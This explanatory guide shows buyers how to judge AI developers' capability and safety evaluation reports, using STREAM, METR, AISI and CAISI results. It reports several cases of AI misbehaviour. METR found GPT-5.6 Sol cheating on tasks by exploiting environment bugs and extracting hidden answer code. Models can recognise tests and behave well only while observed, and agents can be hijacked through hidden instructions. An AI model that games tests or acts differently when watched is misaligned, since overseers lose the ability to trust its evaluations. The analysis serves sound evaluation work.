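The total is at least 4 out of 19, though some grades are debatable. If a person or a model marked the designs, three more criteria apply and the maximum rises to 22. A strict marker would give nothing for the comparison with Mythos 5, because STREAM accepts comparison with a stronger model only for models behind the frontier, and Opus 5 was arguably at the frontier. The scale is also strict about partial disclosure. Anthropic names the snapshot, the time limit and the budget, but earns no points in the three elicitation rows because it meets only part of the minimum requirements.

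A reader with an hour for the rest of the card should start with those three rows. The harness and prompts are directly relevant to whether Opus 5 lacked the ability or only got stuck. Disclosing how much time Anthropic's staff had to discuss the results would add as many points but matter much less.

### Which gaps block reliance

STREAM gives every criterion the same weight and considers a card insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies all of them. None of the three reports from 2025 came close to doing so. A buyer needs less detail than a scientist who wants to replicate the test, but has to know which omissions matter.

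One way to sort omissions is to assume the worst plausible answer for each. An omission *blocks* reliance on the rating if that answer would reverse the decision, and *weakens* it if the answer would only mean giving the rating less weight.

If Agent A's card doesn't explain how the testers handled refusals, the worst plausible answer is that they counted refusals as failures. "Not reached" would then be no evidence about the model's ability, so the committee can't rely on it. The same applies if the card doesn't identify the version tested, outline the elicitation, or explain how the test relates to the threshold. If the card instead omits how the developer recruited its human markers, the score is at worst somewhat off, and the committee can allow for that.

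A missing detail can prevent one decision without affecting another. The hospital can rank A and B without knowing how human programmers would do, because both agents face the same tasks, but it does need to know each developer's harness. A missing margin of error prevents the ranking when the scores are two points apart but hardly matters when they are thirty apart. If a developer has rated its model as dangerous, a lack of detail on elicitation matters less, since more effort by the testers would usually have made the model look even more dangerous.

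The committee may therefore need to treat two cards with equal totals very differently. It should list the blocking gaps first and ignore the total until they are closed. If the vendor can't close one, the committee should proceed as if it had no rating for that decision.

### The wider record

Buyers can expect gaps in disclosure. The Evaluation Cards study by Reuel and colleagues covers roughly 102,000 public results from 30 organisations on 635 benchmarks. Its headline figures are alarming, but each depends on how the researchers counted.

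An entry is one combination of model, benchmark and measure. It counts among the 96.5% that lack a detail needed for a rerun if even one required setting is blank. Most entries need only the temperature and the maximum answer length, but the length was blank in 95.6% of all entries. An entry for an agent also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. The database therefore rarely gives enough detail to rerun a test, but this doesn't show that developers concealed the settings, which may appear in documents the database doesn't include. Having every required setting doesn't guarantee a successful rerun either, because the list leaves out hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices.

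Reuel and colleagues rated the documentation of 635 benchmarks by checking 28 fields for each, including its goals, scoring and known limitations, and averaging them. The median score for completeness was 10.7%, which is what a benchmark gets with three fields filled. But only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching descriptive card in the database, and a benchmark without one scores very low almost automatically. Among the benchmarks on which someone had tested GPT-5, the 64 with a card scored 93% and the others 11%. Since most benchmarks had no card, the median benchmark is one of them. The median score therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks the database covers, and is weak evidence that benchmark makers document their work badly.

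For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, a single party supplied the results, and that party is often not the developer. Outsiders supplied 87% of the 213 results for GPT-5. The developer is most often the only source for tests of agents, at 15.1%, and rarely for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. This is a disadvantage for the hospital, which is buying an agent. EvalEval, the coalition that runs the cards' public site, calls a category with only developers' own results "impressive, but uncorroborated".

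The last figure concerns disagreement between organisations that reported scores for the same model, benchmark and measure. For each such group of scores, the researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest by the full range of the scale. They flagged the group if the result exceeded 0.05, or five points on a percentage scale. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, which gives 0.142, so they flagged that group. In total, they flagged 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%.

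The 7.2% figure is much lower because its denominator is all pairs with more than one party, about 900. Only 181 groups were comparable, so most of those pairs can't have had two scores to compare. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree.

Some of the disagreements may also be matching errors. In samples of 200 names of each kind, the software correctly identified 98.3% of models, but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of measures. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark. The gap is so large that they may not have tested the same thing.

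### Details that should stay secret

Developers can reasonably object that a full description would help attackers and leak test questions into training data. A sample question may name a dangerous pathogen, and a description of elicitation may also show readers how to get past the safeguards. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods may have commercial value.

Most of the checklist raises none of these problems. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, how often the developer ran it or how wide the margin of error was, so a developer that cites security for omitting the number of runs has a weak case. STREAM also drew on advice from biosecurity specialists and people familiar with testing at the major AI companies, and criteria that they flagged as sensitive were changed or dropped.

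Redaction usually works for sample questions. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends printing one question per benchmark, without hazardous details such as the name of the virus, and reporting the methods in full when the benchmark is already public. Publishing one question out of several hundred does little to contaminate a test, and it lets a specialist see what kind of knowledge the test requires.

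Redaction works less well for elicitation, because the sensitive details may be the ones a reader needs. For these, STREAM accepts *attestation*, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the card. STREAM then gives the card the same credit as if the developer had published the details.

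The statement has to cover the specific details that are missing. A useful one would confirm that the institute saw the prompts, tools and limits for a named test of a named version, and found that they followed good practice. "We shared our results with a government institute" deserves no credit, because it leaves out what the institute concluded. The distinction also helps the buyer when a developer's motives for secrecy are unclear. The motive hardly matters if there is an attestation, and without one the details still count as missing, even when the developer has a good reason for withholding them.

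Attestation is still second best to disclosure, because it gives the hospital a conclusion without the evidence needed to check whether that conclusion fits its own case. For example, an institute might approve the elicitation because it matched what a lone amateur could manage, when the hospital is worried about a criminal group. An attestation is also no more reliable than the body that makes it.

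None of the three reports stated which results would have led to a higher tier. Secrecy doesn't explain this omission, because a developer could state them without revealing any dangerous biology. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole and don't want to bind themselves in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative list of such results, which they may later revise. A buyer could then at least see when the developer had departed from the list, and ask why.

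### Full marks for a bad test

STREAM grades only how well an evaluation is reported. A developer could test for biological danger with an easy school chemistry quiz and still get full marks for describing it completely. Another could run an excellent test but score almost nothing because it published only two sentences about it. STREAM acknowledges this limit and warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues worry that their completeness scores will be misread in the same way, and that developers will present thorough documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

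The standard is also stricter than a buyer needs to be in counting only what appears in the card, a rule meant to give readers all the evidence in one place. If the card omits the number of questions but the benchmark's own paper gives it, STREAM awards no points, but the hospital can look the number up. The hospital should first check that the developer ran the whole benchmark, because developers sometimes use a subset or change the format.

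Disclosure makes a bad test easier to catch if someone competent reads the card. A security specialist who sees one sample task from Agent A's cyberattack test can often tell within minutes whether it resembles a real intrusion or a classroom exercise. If nobody on the hospital's committee can do that, the committee should hire a specialist for an afternoon before relying on the tier.

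## How undisclosed test choices change a result

Each gap on the checklist is an undisclosed choice that someone made before or during the test. Some of these choices move a score by less than a point, and others by far more than the difference between Agent A's and Agent B's scores. An inflated programming score makes the hospital expect too much of the agent, and a deflated cyberattack result makes the hospital underestimate the danger. The opposite errors usually do less harm, because the hospital only passes over a good product or takes needless precautions.

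### The software around the model

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. It used two harnesses and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and in long sessions it uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

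ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, at six levels of reasoning effort each. This produced twelve scores on the same benchmark, from 17.5% to 99.9%. The two headline figures are the highest scores from each harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. The 99.9% run also cost less than the best Standard run, at $18,817 against $26,098.

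Readers who don't know about the harness can easily compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is large either way, but part of the advertised gap came from the harness.

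The score a buyer should use depends on the decision. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, so it suits the hospital's ranking of A and B. The Provider Adapter better indicates what a customer will get from a product with the same memory features. OpenAI argued for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and its oldest moves once the history grew long. With retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later measured a gap in the same direction.

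This was a case of weak elicitation, and OpenAI found it because a low score made its model look bad. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools or giving it a better harness, can make it perform as well as a much larger model. A developer that skips such techniques may report "not reached" for a model that a competent attacker could push past the threshold.

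### Token budgets

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. A low cap can end the test before the model has finished. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this effect on cybersecurity tasks. It estimates the length of task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

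AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network for models to take over. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped the test at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported that its model never took over the network, and a buyer would have underestimated the danger.

AISI uses the lower cap of 2.5 million tokens in some of its own work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this keeps results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Because AISI discloses the cap, readers can allow for its effect.

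Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. The average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and the average on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose by 11.9 points. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, larger budgets added 0.3 points.

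They also added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, but that comparison started from 16 million tokens, the top of the range that testers normally use. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The hospital would therefore want to know the token cap behind A's 78% and B's 71%. If a score was still rising when the test stopped, it is only a lower limit. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a cap that was generous for last year's model may hide more of what this year's model can do.

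### How many attempts count

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit multiple answers and counted a task as solved if any was correct. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 without it.

The hospital's agent won't have an answer key when it repairs a script, and the one answer it hands over may not be its best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, most scores fell. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

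Separate runs can raise a score in the same way. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. A developer could report either number for the same model. For everyday work the hospital should use 30%, because the higher figure would make it expect too much of the agent. For a cyberattack test, 83% is more informative because an intruder can often try again. A developer that counts only one attempt in such a test makes the model look less dangerous.

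### Cheating and prompts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three marking rules:

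| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may make the score too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. METR's suite had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

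How the developer counted cheating matters to a buyer even if the test has nothing to do with danger. If A's developer counted cheating as success, the hospital may get an agent that makes a script's checks pass without repairing the script.

METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, though it gives no figure. Prompts can bias a result in either direction. A developer that spends weeks tuning prompts for its own model but runs a rival's model on default settings inflates its lead. If it tries only one plain prompt when testing a model for weapons capabilities, it may conclude that the model lacks an ability that a better prompt would have revealed.

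### Testing one version and selling another

Suppose a cyberattack test has 100 questions. With its safeguards on, a model refuses 30 of them and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the developer leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes, which is how OpenAI treated them for Astra. If the threshold for a tier is 60%, the model falls below it when refusals count as failures and above it in the other two cases.

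Safeguards can also hide an ability without causing an open refusal. Some developers use *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. STREAM warns that an attacker may still be able to retrieve that knowledge, and that people with moderate skill can get around many existing safeguards. A test with the safeguards on fairly measures what the protected product will do for an ordinary user, but it usually underestimates what the model could do for someone who gets past them. Occasionally it overestimates this instead, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

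A developer may run a programming benchmark on a model without the filters that customers get. The score then tends to overstate how well the product performs, because the agent that a hospital buys may refuse harmless jobs or pass them to a weaker model.

*Quantisation* can have a similar effect. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by rounding the billions of numbers it consists of. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the values each number can take from 65,536 to 16. The loss of quality is often slight at 8 bits and tends to grow as the rounding gets coarser. If the developer tests the full version but serves a quantised one, the published score is too high for the product. If it runs its danger tests on the quantised version, the result may understate what the full version can do. The hospital can't inspect the numbers, but it can rerun its fifty old scripts every month and watch for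 a drop.

### Training on the test questions

When test questions end up in a model's training data, researchers call it *contamination*. If a share *c* of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, a model whose real success rate is *p* will score

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

If a model's real success rate is 60% and it answers every leaked question correctly, leaking a fifth of the questions raises its score to 68%. That eight-point gain is larger than A's lead over B. On a programming benchmark, this contamination leads the buyer to expect too much of the product. It can also make a benchmark so uninformative that its makers or users withdraw it.

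Contamination can happen without the developer cheating. One way to check for it is to compare scores on public and hidden questions. OpenAI reports a headline score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but 13.3% on the public games. Contamination could produce such a gap, but so could easier public games. The gap is therefore a reason to ask the developer about contamination, but it isn't evidence that the model had seen the public games.

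### Three runs out of ten

Even when two tests use identical settings, the results can differ by chance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs on The Last Ones. A newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version looks twice as good, but with so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

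The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, its limits are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The limits are (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% and 60%. For six in ten they are about 31% and 83%.

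Both results are therefore compatible with any true rate between 31% and 60%, and a buyer can't conclude from these runs that the newer version is better at this attack. The buyer also can't conclude that the two are equally good, because intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. Comparing the results directly is more reliable. If the versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the versions had instead succeeded in 30 and 60 out of 100 runs each, the intervals would be 22–40% and 50–69%, and the difference would be clear. AISI's view that the newer version was stronger is also based on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which only that version completed.

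The lower limits may matter more than the ranking for a safety decision. Three successes are enough to establish that both versions can carry out the whole attack at least sometimes. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

A result with no successes needs the most care. The upper limit on the success rate is then *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²), which is 28% for ten runs. If Agent A's developer based "upper tier not reached" on ten failed attacks, the true success rate could be more than one in four. Claude Opus 5's two failed attempts at Anthropic's protein-design project are consistent with a success rate as high as 66%.

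These intervals account only for chance, not for errors caused by a poor harness or a low token cap. Running a badly designed test more times narrows the interval but doesn't correct those errors.

### When the model recognises a test

Passing a safety test is useful evidence only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tends to hide its mistakes, and that the test catches 90% of such models and never wrongly flags a model. If the model passes, the chance that it hides mistakes falls to about 1%. Now suppose that most of these models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the test catches only 20% of them. A pass then lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%.

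METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. This makes a result that shows no misbehaviour harder to trust, although it doesn't prove that the reasoning improved the model's behaviour. A result that shows misbehaviour loses much less of its value, because the model misbehaved whether or not it noticed the test. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection.

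The bias leads the buyer to underestimate the danger. The hospital's own trial can have the same weakness, because an agent may be able to tell that fifty old scripts in a folder of copied data are a test. That would make its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it will act on live patient records.

### A well-described test can still predict badly

Full disclosure would let a buyer correct for many of these biases, but it wouldn't show that a score predicts performance outside the test. In biology, for example, leading models had outperformed experts by 2025 on benchmarks of laboratory knowledge, including some with published methods. Many people feared that the models could therefore help novices do dangerous laboratory work.

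In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

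The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from the models, but they may still have helped modestly. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of participants to finish with AI and 19% without. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

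Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate how much models help novices because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Even a complete account of a benchmark's questions, prompts and scoring would not have shown these problems.

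The trial is a limited guide to danger because it used models from mid-2025 and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. More skilled users might get more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial therefore doesn't justify dismissing a developer's warning about a model from 2026. It is still a reason for the hospital to ask what people have achieved with a model, as well as how the model scored.

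### Questions for the developer

| Choice | Direction of bias | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Too low if it discards what the model has learned; too high for a buyer whose product lacks the same features | Which harness did you use, and does the product run on it? |
| Elicitation | Too low if weak | How long did you spend improving the setup, and was the score still rising? |
| Token budget | Too low if the cap cuts off long tasks | What was the cap, and what happened when you raised it? |
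| Number of attempts | Too high for everyday work if the best attempt counts; too low for danger if only one does | How many attempts did the model get, which one counted, and did it receive feedback? |
| Prompts | Either way | Who wrote the prompts, and did you put equal effort into each model? |
| Counting of cheating | Too high if cheating counts as success; possibly too low if it counts as failure | How did you look for cheating, and what is the score under each rule? |
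| Safeguards | Usually too low on a danger test if they are on | Which safeguards were on, and how did you count refusals? |
| Quantisation | Too high if only customers get the rounded version; too low on a danger test of that version | Do you serve the model at the precision you tested? |
| Training on test questions | Too high | Could the questions have been in the training data, and how does the model score on unpublished ones? |
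| Number of runs | Either way | How many runs did you make, and what is the 95% interval? |
| Recognition of the test | Makes the model look safer | How often did the model mention being tested, and did it behave differently when it did? |
| Distance from real use | Either way | Has anyone measured what people can do with the model? |

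## Comparing a developer's claims with independent measurements

A developer that answers all of those questions has still chosen which tests to publish. Buyers can see the effect of that choice only when someone else tests the model more widely. This is rare, because almost every published score comes from a single party. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran wider tests on V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro is *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run it, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission or servers.

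### Two months behind, or eight

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those V4 Pro did well on. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the temperature, the system prompt and the highest level of reasoning. The developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a "Think Max" mode that adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible. A tester who left out that instruction might have underestimated the model.

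CAISI then reran GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's score. A much lower score would most likely have meant a mistake in CAISI's own setup.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out tests. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, and hasn't published it. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases measure how much of the new version works. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

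| Benchmark | Field | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Programming | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | No result |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | 87% |
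| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | 92% |

Someone could make V4 Pro look better or worse than Opus 4.6 by choosing which rows of this table to show. On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro averages 90.6% and Opus 4.6 averages 88.8%. On the other four, V4 Pro averages 49% and Opus 4.6 averages 62%. A buyer who saw only the science and mathematics scores would think the models were about equal, even though every score was accurate.

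CAISI's results don't show that DeepSeek chose its tests to mislead anyone, since developers may simply report the tests they worked towards. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public programming test but 44% on PortBench, the hidden one. Contamination could explain the drop, but GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may instead be harder and separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly.

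DeepSeek has since reported more, including cybersecurity results, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), where it acknowledges "a measurable gap" between the new model and the leading closed ones.

### What 199 points mean

CAISI combined the results into one score per model using *item response theory*, which comes from human testing. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

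*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

The *odds* of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are then *e*^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and V4 Pro has 800, so the ratio is

10^((999 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 3.1

Opus 4.6 therefore has roughly three times the odds of solving a task, which doesn't mean it solves three times as many tasks. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance, Opus 4.6 has about a 97% chance. CAISI's margins of error, 27 and 28 points, put the true odds ratio between about 2.5 and 3.9.

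No row in the table shows an odds ratio as large as three. The largest is about two, on ARC-AGI-2 (63% against 46%). Average scores understate part of the difference because benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of solving each task in the easy half of a test and a 1% chance of solving each task in the hard half. Tripling its odds on every task raises its average only from 50% to about 51%.

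The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If so, Opus 4.6 should lead on every benchmark, but V4 Pro leads on four of the nine. Some of that may be chance, since OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems. But V4 Pro may also be relatively good at mathematics and weak at hacking, which a single score can't show. The research institute Ai2 warns that even within one benchmark, an average can hide differences between abilities. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the standard methods were designed for the conditions of human testing, which AI benchmark data often doesn't meet.

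CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total. For the cybersecurity test in the table, CAISI had V4 Pro's results on only part of the test and used the statistical model to estimate the full score. The eight-month figure is therefore rough. The hospital would learn more from the two programming rows than from the total.

### What Z.ai claimed and what it left out

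Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at similar token use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) largely supports the first claim but casts doubt on the second. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. That gap is about three times the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the spring.

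CAISI's results on SWE-benchVerified, the public programming test, also count against Z.ai's claim. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Differences in the harness or token budget might explain some of the disagreement, and CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

CAISI took steps to avoid underrating GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also ran an 8-bit version of the model, which seems to be what Z.ai serves to customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, which helped show that rounding to 8 bits had done little to reduce performance.

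Z.ai reported no results at all for cyberattack ability, agent security or safeguards. CAISI tested all three:

- GLM-5.2's cyberattack ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, and probably the highest of any open-weight model at the time.
- In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American ones.
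- The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

So Z.ai had left out a result that would have helped its case as well as some that would have hurt it. When a developer reports nothing on hijacking, the hospital should record the result as missing rather than assume the agent failed. It should still find out how well the agent resists hijacking before letting it read incoming messages.

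### Objections to the comparison

Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI's two assessments describe it in a few lines and don't include a sample task. In May CAISI promised a fuller description, but July's was only slightly longer. A developer that reported a test this way would lose points under STREAM. Readers also have to trust that CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, and the list changes between assessments. The July results include ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, but not ARC-AGI-2.

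Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the risk of contamination justifies keeping tests secret, although his company builds such tests and so has an interest in the matter. The finding about V4 Pro doesn't depend on PortBench alone, because the model trailed by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2, which another organisation owns. Anyone who doubts the public scores can download the model and rerun those tests.

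Taylor (2026), who founded CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues for public, standardised tests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. But making every test public would remove the protection against contamination that makes PortBench useful. NIST itself advises evaluators to publish a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest, or at least to disclose the configuration. CAISI has published its token limits and the agent software it used. Releasing a few PortBench tasks would answer much of the objection to private tests while keeping most of the protection against contamination.

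The other objection is that the US government, which runs CAISI, has a stake in the result. NIST's 2025 release on CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and describes CAISI as part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. An assessor with that mission could favour American models without falsifying anything, by choosing to test fields in which they lead.

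Fixing the list in advance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to write it. CAISI has published results that don't suit its government, which is more reassuring. It found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. A buyer can reasonably trust the individual scores more than the headline conclusions drawn from them.

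Buyers should also check the configuration of the American models. In the July capability tests, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so their cybersecurity scores in particular may be too high for the versions customers get.

### How a buyer can do the same

The hospital can copy CAISI's method on a small scale, starting with a developer's published score on a public test. The test should resemble the work the hospital wants done. GPQA-Diamond would be a poor choice for a coding agent because it consists of multiple-choice questions. Reproducing a GPQA-Diamond score shows that the model is running properly, but not that the agent software around it is.

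A contractor could instead run Agent A on 100 tasks drawn at random from the programming benchmark, with the developer's harness and token cap. The margin of error on 100 tasks is 8 points, so a result of 75% would be consistent with the developer's 78%, but 60% would not. If the result is inconsistent, the contractor should look for an error in the setup and, if there isn't one, ask the vendor about the difference. Until someone explains it, the same error could affect any further comparison.

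Once the score matches, the hospital can use its fifty old scripts as a held-out test. Before the first run, the committee should decide which scripts to use and what counts as a successful repair. Both agents should get the same prompts, limits and number of attempts.

Scripts that both agents repair, or that neither does, don't show which agent is better. Suppose B repairs 12 that A can't, and A repairs four that B can't. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. That is a good reason to stop relying on A's seven-point lead, though it doesn't prove that B is better. Since the vendor may see any script the hospital runs through its service, the hospital should keep twenty more unused to test the next version.

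### What public bodies test

The hospital can't build its own test of cyberattack ability, so it has to look for public results. CAISI's assessments cover cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics, and some include hijacking and safeguards. CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluation in federal procurement. But in these public reports, CAISI mostly assesses Chinese models and uses American ones for comparison. If Agent A runs on an American model, the hospital may find only a few scores for it in a table.

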